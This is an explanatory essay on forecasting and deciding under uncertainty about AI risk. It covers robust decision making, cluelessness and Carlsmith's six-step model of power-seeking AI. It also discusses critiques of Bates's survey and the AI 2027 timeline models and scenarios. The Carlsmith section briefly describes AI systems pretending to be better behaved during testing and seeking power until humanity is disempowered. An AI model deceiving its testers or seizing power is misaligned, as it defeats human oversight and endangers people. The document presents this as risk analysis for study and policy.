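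The example assumes a value for the policy's effect, which nobody knows. If the policy cut the risk by a tenth instead of a half, it would be worthwhile only at risks above 10%, and neither estimate would justify it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, give this uncertainty as one reason why decision-makers have made little use of forecasts. Someone who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given action would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions instead, such as how AI would develop under different investment or diplomatic choices.

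### Options that hold up in many futures

When nobody can do the research in time, planners can use robust decision making, which starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run a computer model of the system under many combinations of assumptions and record whether the plan meets its goals each time. They then look for conditions that the failures share, and the planners revise the plan to cope with them. According to a profile of the RAND researcher Robert Lempert in Scientia (2018), the aim is to find the strategies that perform best across the largest range of futures.

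In 2012 two of Lempert's colleagues, David Groves and Jordan Fischbach, helped the US Bureau of Reclamation use the method to study the next 50 years of the Colorado River Basin. Demand was growing, the basin had been through a decade of drought, and the climate was changing, so past flows were a poor guide to future ones. The chapter *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* describes how the seven states that share the river used the analysis to find ways of managing water that made the basin less vulnerable. Southern California's main water supplier had a similar problem. Its plans had always allowed for natural swings between wet and dry years, and from 2010 it also tested them against a broader range of uncertainties, including climate change. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes a robust-decision-making study, completed in early 2020, of the supplier's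 2015 plan.

The same reasoning helps with the invented policy. Suppose the official can give up 0.1 to find out which risk estimate is right before deciding. The table shows each plan's gain or loss compared with doing nothing.

| Plan | If the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt the policy now | −0.81 | +0.5 |
| Pay 0.1 to find out, then decide | −0.1 | +0.4 |

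The last plan is never the best in hindsight, but it is at most 0.1 worse than the best. Doing nothing can be 0.5 worse, and adopting immediately can be 0.81 worse.

Sarma and colleagues sort AI policies in a similar way. They think some investments are worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, including technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends in their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline, such as strict near-term safety requirements if little time remains, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if there is plenty. Better forecasts still help because they show when to switch policies.

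Sarma and colleagues suggest some signs that would require planners to revise long timelines, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. By November 2026 the best models could finish tasks of about a working week, so the first sign may not be far off. But Sarma and colleagues advise against treating such signs as automatic triggers for a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that the benchmarks' designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

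A plan is robust only against the uncertainties the planner considered. Sarma and colleagues also say that support for American AI research, computing infrastructure and talent should continue whatever the timeline. This may be robust to uncertainty about dates but not about risk, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% may think faster progress raises it. The water planners could run a model of a river system whose basic workings they understood. Nobody has a model of AI development nearly as good, so people have to choose the range of futures by judgment. If they include every risk estimate from one in a million to 99%, no costly policy will look good across the whole range.

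### Policies for people who disagree about the risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible" and to reject restrictions on AI development. Governments can follow this advice without agreeing on how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe.

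But the test is stricter than it may seem. At a cost of 0.1 units, the invented policy is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 0.2%, and the median estimates of both the superforecasters and the experts are higher than that. If the risk is negligible, though, the policy loses 0.1 units, so to pass the test it would need at least that much in other benefits, which better defences against hacking might bring. Without those benefits, a government that followed the advice strictly would reject the policy, even though it is worth adopting at both groups' median estimates.

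One reader of the essay asked whether policies shouldn't also be "on balance helpful even if the risk is high". A free measure with a few side benefits that cut the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth would pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test. But if the risk is 3%, the measure would only reduce the expected loss from 3 units to 2.97, and a government that stopped there would have done almost nothing about the danger. When preparing for a high risk would mean a loss if the risk is low, the government has to judge how likely each case is, even if it never writes down a number.

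### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions that require sacrifices. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. The people and companies who benefit from open models would bear most of the loss, and the government would have to persuade them to accept it because of a speculative future danger.

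A burden of proof implies a judgment about how bad each possible mistake is, as the invented policy shows. Adopting the policy loses 0.81 units if the risk is 0.38%, and declining it loses 0.5 units if the risk is 3%. The official should therefore adopt the policy when the chance that 3% is right exceeds 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.5), or about 62%. Requiring 90% confidence instead would mean treating the loss from wrongly adopting the policy as 4.5 units, more than five times the 0.81 in the example.

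That might be right. Restrictions on freedom can set precedents and remain after the reasons for them are gone, and the invented figure of 1 unit leaves this out. But then the demand for proof rests on a judgment about the value of freedom, which people can debate openly. Uncertainty about the risk favours neither side until somebody judges how bad each mistake would be.

Many people make the opposite claim, that governments should prepare for AI to arrive soon because preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If it arrives in 2050, a country that started in the 2020s will have built testing facilities and expertise earlier than it needed to. If it arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. Sarma and colleagues set out this argument and then the case against it. Clumsy regulation favours large companies over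 small ones, can hold back defensive uses of AI, and may discourage research in ways that nobody can measure. People underrate these harms because they are spread out and slow to appear. Taken far enough, the argument for preparing early would also justify almost any spending on safety.

The argument works well for testing facilities, which are useful in most futures, and poorly for a halt to AI development, which would be very expensive if the danger proved small. It also matters who has to supply the proof. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that companies may build AI unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Drug regulators require manufacturers to show that a drug is safe before selling it, and anyone who thinks of AI that way will expect AI companies to show that their systems are safe.

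### When the sign is unknown

The policy considered so far could waste money but could not make a catastrophe more likely. Many real proposals could make one more likely. For example, a restriction might slow careless companies, or it might drive the work to countries with less oversight.

Suppose the official is only partly sure that the policy halves the risk, and thinks it may instead raise the risk by half. If s is the chance that it helps, the average saving falls from 50r to 50r × (2s − 1). At a cost of 0.1, the policy is worth adopting at a risk of 3% if s is above 53%, but at a risk of 0.38% only if s is above 76%. The official could previously choose this policy without research into the size of the risk, but now needs research into the policy's effects.

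Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem *cluelessness*. Hilary Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* argues that some forms of it are harmless. If you stop to help an old woman across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay will probably mean that they have a different child. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, depends on whether you stopped. These effects don't fade with time, and they don't cancel out either, because the sum of many random steps tends to move further from zero as the steps add up. So there is roughly an even chance that helping her makes the history of the world worse.

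Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it should not affect the decision. For any story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out in the expected value, leaving only the foreseeable benefit.

*Complex cluelessness* arises when we have specific reasons to think one action will have much better long-run effects than another, other specific reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent, but saving children also changes the size of the population for generations. This population effect could matter more than the direct benefit, and there are serious arguments both that a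 larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments rest on different kinds of evidence, so we can't assume they cancel out.

There are specific reasons to expect a public campaign about the dangers of AI to lower existential risk, and others to expect it to raise that risk. Strategy researchers try to find a way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves suggests that people in this position might reasonably hold a range of probabilities instead of one. Take the policy that costs 0.1, a risk of 0.38%, and an official who thinks that the chance of it helping is somewhere between 50% and 80%. Some values in the range favour the policy and others count against it. Greaves compares three rules for such cases:

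- Under the liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. The official may do either.
- Under the restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if it is at least as good as the alternatives on every probability. The official may do neither.
- Under the supervaluational rule, it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible.

Greaves thinks the supervaluational rule best captures the discomfort people feel about such decisions, but the official cannot work out what to do from any of the three rules.

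Greaves also doubts that the problem is as deep as it feels. Governments deciding whether to go to war and people deciding whether to have children face arguments on both sides and have no formula for weighing them. Most people learn to live with that and use their judgment. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited (2019)* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The comparison with everyday life is only partly reassuring for AI strategy, because a funder may never learn whether a campaign raised or lowered the risk, whereas someone who chooses the wrong university course usually finds out and can change it.

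### Is doing nothing any safer?

Commenters on the 2019 post about strategy research disagreed about what to do when predictions are weak. One wanted rich foundations to spend some of their money on ideas that most people think are crazy, as start-up investors do. Another replied that this works only if such projects do good on average, and that we should expect large changes to a complex system to do harm unless we have reason to think otherwise. A third objected that this argument applies equally to doing nothing, because we are just as clueless about its effects. When told that a somewhat predictive model would be enough, the third commenter agreed that the answer depends on the case.

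The objector had a point, because doing nothing isn't neutral. While a funder waits, AI companies carry on, and building machines smarter than people is a very large change to a complex system. A rule that presumes large changes are harmful would count against the technology at least as strongly as against the funder's attempt to influence it. But a funder who waits keeps the money and can act later with better information, which is an advantage over most actions. This advantage shrinks as powerful AI gets closer. If it is two years away, a funder who waits three years for better evidence has in effect decided not to act before it arrives.

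### Tiny chances of vast losses

The loss from the hypothetical catastrophe is only 100 times the cost of the policy. If it were a million times the cost, the policy would be worth adopting at any risk above two in a million. Almost every published estimate of AI risk is higher than that, so the decision would depend on the size of the loss and hardly at all on forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. Some people count all the lives that might ever exist among the losses from extinction, which makes existential risk everyone's top priority at all times. Even if we count only people alive today, a 1% chance of losing billions of lives seems to justify drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would be very unwise to take such measures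 based on numbers with so little evidence behind them.

A 1% chance isn't tiny, however. People insure their houses against far smaller risks, and engineers would not accept a 1-in-10,000 chance that a critical part of a nuclear power station will fail. But the chance that a particular project will make the difference really is tiny.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney works through such a case in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. *Longtermism* is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on our effects on the far future, and the obvious objection is that nobody can predict those effects. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on a health programme in poor countries, which would save about 333 lives (10,000 years of healthy life), with spending it on reducing existential risk.

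To estimate how much the alternative would help, Tarsney assumed that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for that time. That would be about 10¹⁶ hours of work, and $1 million buys about 20,000 hours. If every hour helps equally, $1 million raises the chance of survival by 2 in 100 trillion. Tarsney chose assumptions unfavorable to longtermism and thought the true figure was probably much higher.

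Tarsney then allowed for unpredictability. The benefit of surviving lasts only until some event erases the difference between surviving and dying out. For example, a later catastrophe might kill everyone anyway, or another civilisation might have taken our place. He assumed that such events occur at a constant rate. If humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life every year, as he estimates it does today, the project's expected benefit is 6 billion × 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ = 0.00012 healthy years per year. It would take about 83 million years to match the health programme, so the project has the higher expected benefit only if such events occur less than about once in 83 million years. If humanity settles other stars, the benefit grows roughly with the cube of time, and the project has the higher expected benefit as long as such events occur less than about once in 7,400 years.

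The result changes when Tarsney allows for uncertainty about these assumptions. He gives settling the stars a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if that happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that wiping-out events are rarer than once in a million years. Those two small chances make the project at least 47 times as valuable as the health programme. But the advantage now depends on improbable assumptions as well as on the tiny chance that the money makes any difference. Tarsney calls the challenge serious but not fatal, and concludes that the case for longtermism rests either on plausible but unproven claims about the world or on a willingness to base decisions on tiny probabilities.

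For AI, much of this argument may be unnecessary. Tarsney cites an estimate which implies that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At that rate, $1 million would reduce it by one in 10 million, which would save 800 of the 8 billion people alive today on average. This is more than twice as many as the health programme saves, without counting anyone in the future. With Tarsney's own pessimistic figure, the same money saves 0.00016 lives. The two results differ by a factor of five million, and neither is based on evidence about what past grants have achieved. For a funder who cares mainly about people alive today, this uncertainty matters more than the eightfold gap between the superforecasters and the experts.

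Tarsney also assumes that the project helps and ignores harmful side effects. His calculation therefore addresses the worry that good effects won't last, but not Greaves's worry that we can't tell good effects from bad. If a project is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero however many lives the future holds. If it is slightly more likely to raise the risk, the enormous number of future lives that made it look attractive becomes a reason against it.

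## How do researchers model AI risk with numbers?

The decisions in the last section all started from a figure for the risk, such as 3%. Researchers usually produce one by splitting the catastrophe into steps, estimating the chance of each step assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying those chances together. For example, if there is a 50% chance of rain, and a football match has a 20% chance of being cancelled if it rains, the chance that rain cancels the match is 10%.

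### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known model of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that humanity permanently loses control to power-seeking AI systems by 2070. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and their picture of the world is accurate enough to include what they could gain from power over people.

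| Step (each assumes the ones above it) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
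| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each figure. For the third step, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, but he thought a system might pretend to be better behaved than it is. For the fourth, he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings, but he doubted that every company and country would heed them. For the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of ending human control.

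He asked readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he used low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the steps. If he had only become certain of the first step, the product would have risen to just 7.9%, so he must also have become more worried about at least one later step or about dangers that the six steps leave out. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain and accepts his other figures gets 9.9%.

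### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith discussed three ways the result can still be misleading, all of which tend to make it too low.

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities covers only one path to catastrophe. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or systems that don't meet his definition might seek power anyway. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He entirely left out scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

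People also find it hard to estimate the chance of a step while imagining that the earlier steps have happened. Nate Silver had this trouble when he multiplied Trump's chances at six stages of the nomination. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, the third, fourth and fifth steps each have an 80% chance, and if it isn't, they each have a 20% chance. Someone who overlooks this connection between the steps will give each one 50% and get 12.5% for all three, but the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%. Once the third step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the next two steps are more likely than they looked at the start.

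The estimate also depends on how many steps the modeller divides the argument into. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never assigns a step more than 80% can get at most 41% from a four-step argument and 11% from a ten-step one, even if every step is almost sure to happen. Carlsmith checked for this by cutting his argument to three steps, which gave 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 5% again. He didn't think the check showed much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six steps. Using fewer steps can also distort the estimate, since one broad step can hide several things that all have to go wrong.

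### Uncertain steps and the choice of average

Carlsmith's main calculation uses a single figure for each step, though people are often very unsure of those figures. Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argued that this makes the risk look higher than it probably is. Bates, a health economist, wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds artificial general intelligence, and said a change to 3% would greatly alter its plans.

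Bates searched for published models that set out their steps and gave each one a probability, and found eleven. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten were reviews of it that put different numbers into his steps. Bates then surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's six steps that assumes artificial general intelligence has been invented. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

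The next stage was a simulation with 5,000 runs. In each run, the computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. About half of the results were below 3%, while around one in twenty were 50% or more. Many results were low because one low answer makes the product low, and high answers can't make up for it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, even if the sixth answer is 100%.

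Bates summarised the 5,000 results by converting each probability to odds (a 20% chance is odds of 0.25) and taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is the 5,000th root of their product. Converted back to a probability, this gave 1.6%.

A smaller case shows how much the choice of average matters. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance. The chance of both is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, all equally likely. The ordinary mean is 25%, the median is 9%, and Bates's method gives 12.5%. If these are the four possibilities, the chance of catastrophe is 25%. Insurance that costs 15 and pays 100 is worth buying at that risk, but someone who relied on the 12.5% would turn it down.

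Several commenters on the essay made this objection. The simulations with a risk of 50% or more already contribute at least 0.05 × 50% = 2.5% to the overall chance, so that chance can't be 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the simulations was 9.65%, almost the same as the product of the respondents' ordinary average answers. It had to be, because when the steps vary independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. Simulating the uncertainty therefore did not lower the overall risk. The choice of average did. (The 18.7% was higher because Bates had also used the geometric mean of odds to average the answers to each step.)

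Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a respectable way to combine different people's forecasts, and some commenters agreed. That defence is weaker here because each simulated result mixes answers from up to six people, so it isn't a forecast that anyone made. The headline figure also depended on a few extreme answers, and rose to about 7% when they were trimmed, as a commenter had suggested. Another commenter tried the model on random numbers between 10% and 90%. These average 50%, so the product of six of them averages 1.6%, which happens to match Bates's headline figure.

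Bates cared more about the spread of results than about any average, and the essay is more persuasive on this point. Suppose houses in a neighbourhood have an average 10% chance of fire each year, but those wired by one bad electrician have a 50% chance and the rest have a 1% chance. A homeowner who learns this should find out who wired their house, because they would replace the wiring in one case and do very little in the other. Similarly, a funder might learn more from research into whether the risk is high or low than from a better average.

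The survey shows that 42 people disagreed about AI risk, but readers can't tell from an answer of 50% whether the outcome depends on a fact that research could uncover or on choices that nobody has made yet. If it depends on choices, it might be better to try to influence them.

### Turning a trend into a date

Carlsmith's first step is about when powerful AI will arrive, which forecasters have modeled separately. The most detailed models are from the AI Futures Project, which published two timeline models with its scenario *AI 2027*. The simpler one started from METR's 80% time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI completes four times in five. It set the horizon at 15 minutes at the start of 2025 and estimated when it would be long enough for a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do a company's programming far faster and more cheaply than its staff. One forecaster guessed that the required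 horizon was a month and a half, and another guessed that it was ten years.

The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to two shapes of growth. In one, the horizon doubled about every 4.5 months. In the other, each doubling took 10% less time than the last, so the doublings took 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on. Even infinitely many of these shrinking doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years and the choice of required horizon has little effect on the forecast date. At 2,000 working hours a year, the horizon on this curve takes 29 months to reach a month and a half and 37 months to reach ten years. With steady doubling, it takes 45 and 73 months.

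titotal, who is a computational physicist, went through the code. In titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), one example comes from a Reddit user who set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026. titotal also fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each to METR's eleven data points. They matched the data about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The data at the time could not tell them apart.

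The critique also found a mistake in a widely shared graph. The graph showed a rising curve of time horizons alongside METR's measurements, and people connected with the project posted new AI models' scores on it as signs that the prediction was coming true. The forecasting model hadn't produced the curve. Eli Lifland, one of its two main forecasters, had drawn a simplified version in which each doubling took 15% less time than the one before, not 10%. He meant to replace it but ran out of time. When he compared the curve with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario does, it was barely within their range. This is why METR's horizons kept pace with the model's trajectory but lagged well behind the published curve when the project graded its predictions.

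Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to correct several errors and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and that nobody had published a better model. titotal thought the model had too many adjustable parameters for so few data points. Because the forecast was written as code, a stranger could find its mistakes, which would not have been possible with a hunch.

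### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with one, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It starts from the inputs to AI progress, mainly computing power and human researchers, and converts them into *effective compute*, a measure that counts better software as if it were extra computing power. It then extends METR's time-horizon trend as effective compute grows. The forecaster guesses what time horizon AI would need to be an "automated coder", able to replace a company's whole programming staff. In the model, research speeds up as AI takes over coding. Later stages cover *research taste*, or skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.

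With Lifland's middle estimates, the older model had given January 2027 for the superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding, partly because software improvements get harder to find | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting the computing power needed for experiments | about 1 year |
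| Updated estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year |

Most of the five years came from better modelling rather than new evidence about AI. A bug in the old code accounted for part of the first change. Anyone who planned around the old output would have been misled partly by flaws present from the start.

The project acknowledged that only some inputs rest on data and that the rest are guesses. Kokotajlo did not know whether an automated coder would need a time horizon of one month or 100 years. When he replaced only his accelerating trend with steady doubling, his date moved five years later, to 2034. Both forecasters then adjusted the model's results by hand, so the published forecasts are judgments informed by the model. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found yet.

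Several newspapers overstated how much Kokotajlo had changed his forecast because they compared different kinds of figure. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland separated the most likely year, the median (the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance), and the model's output when every input is set to its middle value. *AI 2027* showed roughly the most likely year. When it came out, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The newspapers compared the scenario's date with the new model's output for Lifland's inputs, and reported the difference as Kokotajlo's change of mind.

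In the spring of 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to a newer version of METR's measurements. In August the AI Futures Project made a more important change and stopped relying on time horizons alone. It now preferred a method based on *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028.

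This largely removes the problem of the unknown threshold. Raising the threshold to 32, as the full model suggests, adds less than four months. By contrast, raising the horizon from one month to 100 years takes about ten more doublings, which adds over three years at four months per doubling.

But nobody knows the present uplift very well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study, while Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4 in an internal survey. The simple method gives spring 2030 if the uplift starts at 1.04 and autumn 2027 if it starts at 4. The new method is still an improvement, because it relies on a starting point that somebody could measure instead of a threshold that nobody can know.

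Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident when the methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. The project's members acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results first.

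The model also now allows for the time it takes to train a new AI system before software improvements can take effect, which makes an extremely fast takeoff less likely. The forecasts now assume that progress goes as fast as the technology permits, so a government considering a slowdown should read them as what would happen if it did nothing.

### Mapping the whole argument

Timeline models cover roughly the part of the argument before Carlsmith's third step. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to map the whole argument. In their main report, published in 2022, the researchers drew the debate as a network of claims, including claims about how soon AI will match human abilities, whether progress will then be abrupt, and whether a trained system might pursue aims its makers did not intend. An arrow connects two claims when the truth of one affects the probability of the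 other. The researchers also built a software version that lets people enter their own probabilities.

A network avoids two of the faults of a chain. One claim can affect several others, so the difficulty of controlling AI can raise the chances of three steps at once, as in the earlier example. A network can also include alternative routes to catastrophe. If two independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

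Bates hoped that MTAIR would supply definitive numbers to replace those from the survey. But a network needs far more numbers than a chain. A claim that depends on three yes-or-no claims needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of answers, and a claim that depends on ten needs 1,024. Carlsmith could defend each of six estimates in a few paragraphs, but nobody could do that for thousands.

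### What the models are good for

Models like these are most useful for finding where people disagree. In Bates's survey, the answers of the 14 self-described experts implied a 29.6% risk, against 18.7% for the whole group. The two groups gave similar answers on most steps, but the experts put the chance that a misbehaving AI would disempower humanity at 76%, while the average for everyone was 57%. Bates attributed almost all of the gap in overall risk to this step. However, substituting the experts' figure into the whole group's calculation gives 24.9%, so the step explains a little over half of the gap. That is still a good reason to debate containment first.

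The models also show which inputs are worth studying. When a model multiplies its steps together, raising a 95% step to certainty barely changes the total, while raising a 40% step to certainty multiplies it by 2.5. Carlsmith's total would rise to 32% if his third and fifth steps were certain, but to at most 10% if his first two were.

None of this shows that the probabilities are right. Forecasters can grade a timeline model when its dates arrive, and can check its intermediate predictions sooner, as the AI Futures Project did in November. Carlsmith's 5% can't be tested this way, because his later steps concern events that would happen at most once, and multiplying six judgments adds no evidence for them. His range of 1% to 40% also includes the 2% at which the hypothetical policy in the last section becomes worth adopting, so an official who used his model would still have to decide which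 inputs to believe.

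## What can scenarios, games, history and conceptual analysis show?

The numerical models are weakest at steps where nobody has data, such as whether governments would act in time to stop a dangerous AI system. Researchers study those steps by writing scenarios, running games, comparing AI with past cases and analysing the ideas behind a plan. These methods rarely yield a reliable probability, but people can often find flaws in a plan without one.

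### Scenarios

A scenario describes one way the future could unfold, with each event leading to the next. Planners often write several and test a policy against each. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, the UK Government Office for Science chose the six uncertainties it thought would shape AI most. Even with only two possible outcomes for each, there would be 64 combinations, so the office used research and judgment to pick a few that made sense and wrote them up as five scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* also has five, based on whether AI-run research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates or several compete.

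In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) follow one story in far more detail. They explain that they started from the present, wrote the period up to mid-2025, and kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times, until they had a version they found plausible, in which the United States and China race each other to superintelligence. They later added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises. According to the *AI 2027* website, they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

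*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, argues that anyone proposing an AI policy should try to write a story in which it works. One of its examples is retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, as governments have done with earlier technologies. The writer has to say what happens next. Perhaps office workers move into manual jobs, but then the writer has to explain why there are enough of those jobs and why AI researchers don't soon automate them too. The writer should also ask whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. Stories about treaties often fail this test because the countries that signed still have reasons to cheat.

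Writing a scenario exposed a gap in the project's own plan without anyone having to forecast anything. Its members wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could replace programmers. When they wrote the story out, they saw that neither country could trust such a deal without technology to check on the other, and much of that technology did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to build it, and verification moved up their list of real policy priorities.

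A scenario can also serve as a measuring stick. Lifland and Kokotajlo spell out four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how you expect the future to go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or going somewhere else entirely. If they are on track, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the story.
4. Speed up or slow down your forecast of the rest to match.

If a scenario puts an event 21 months after publication and the world moves at 75% of the scenario's pace, the event should come after 28 months, or after 35 months at 60% of the pace. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project applied this method to *AI 2027* and estimated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

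The method assumes that the world is following the scenario's path at a different speed, but in some respects it isn't. In the scenario, China's leader commits to a national AI effort in mid-2026 and begins merging the country's best researchers into one group. The forecasters had seen no sign of this by August. They had also imagined the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the real gap looked more like zero to two months. A company nine months ahead could stop for half a year to fix a safety problem and keep its lead, which a company two weeks ahead could not do. Simply slowing the scenario down would therefore overestimate how long the leader could pause for safety. The third step is to look for such departures, but there is no rule for deciding when there are too many.

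Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true. If a story contains 20 independent claims, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them come true is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. But detail also makes a story easier to picture, and people judge events they can easily picture to be more likely, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this heuristic affects writers as well as readers, and that a story can't easily show which parts its writers are sure of, since it would be awkward to write that the government nationalises AI "with 38% probability". Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) says that planners are more likely to get stuck on their first estimate when they work from a single scenario.

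Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, suggested in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that things would go more slowly about four times in five. Readers who see only the scenario's title get the year without that caveat.

One remedy is to attach forecasts to the stages of a story. At the *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, participants wrote five-stage scenarios that ran from the present to superintelligence, then discussed them in groups of three. They asked one another, for example, when they would expect superintelligence if they saw a story come true up to the third stage, and how likely they would then think a good future was. Two people may find the same story unlikely for different reasons, and their answers show at which stage they start to disagree.

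### A scenario of what should happen

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction." Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario had to show American leaders making only good decisions and everyone else behaving believably, which includes cheating when it benefits them.

In the story, the United States and China agree to track AI chips and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. They jointly raise the permitted level of AI and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. Those systems then work for years on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

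Because of the rule about rivals, the team had to work out what a rival that cheated could do. They estimated that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If China hid the other 1.5% and used them all for a secret project, it would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a dangerous level. The deal therefore has a time limit, which the team would have missed if they had only proposed slowing down.

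The rule about America has a drawback. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo said the team puts the chance of anything like the plan happening at 5–20%, and he gave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. One reader of the announcement praised the detail but objected that the story depends on American politicians adopting the AI safety community's view of the world by 2028. The reader thought it more likely that a worried government would take over the AI companies, a possibility missing from the story.

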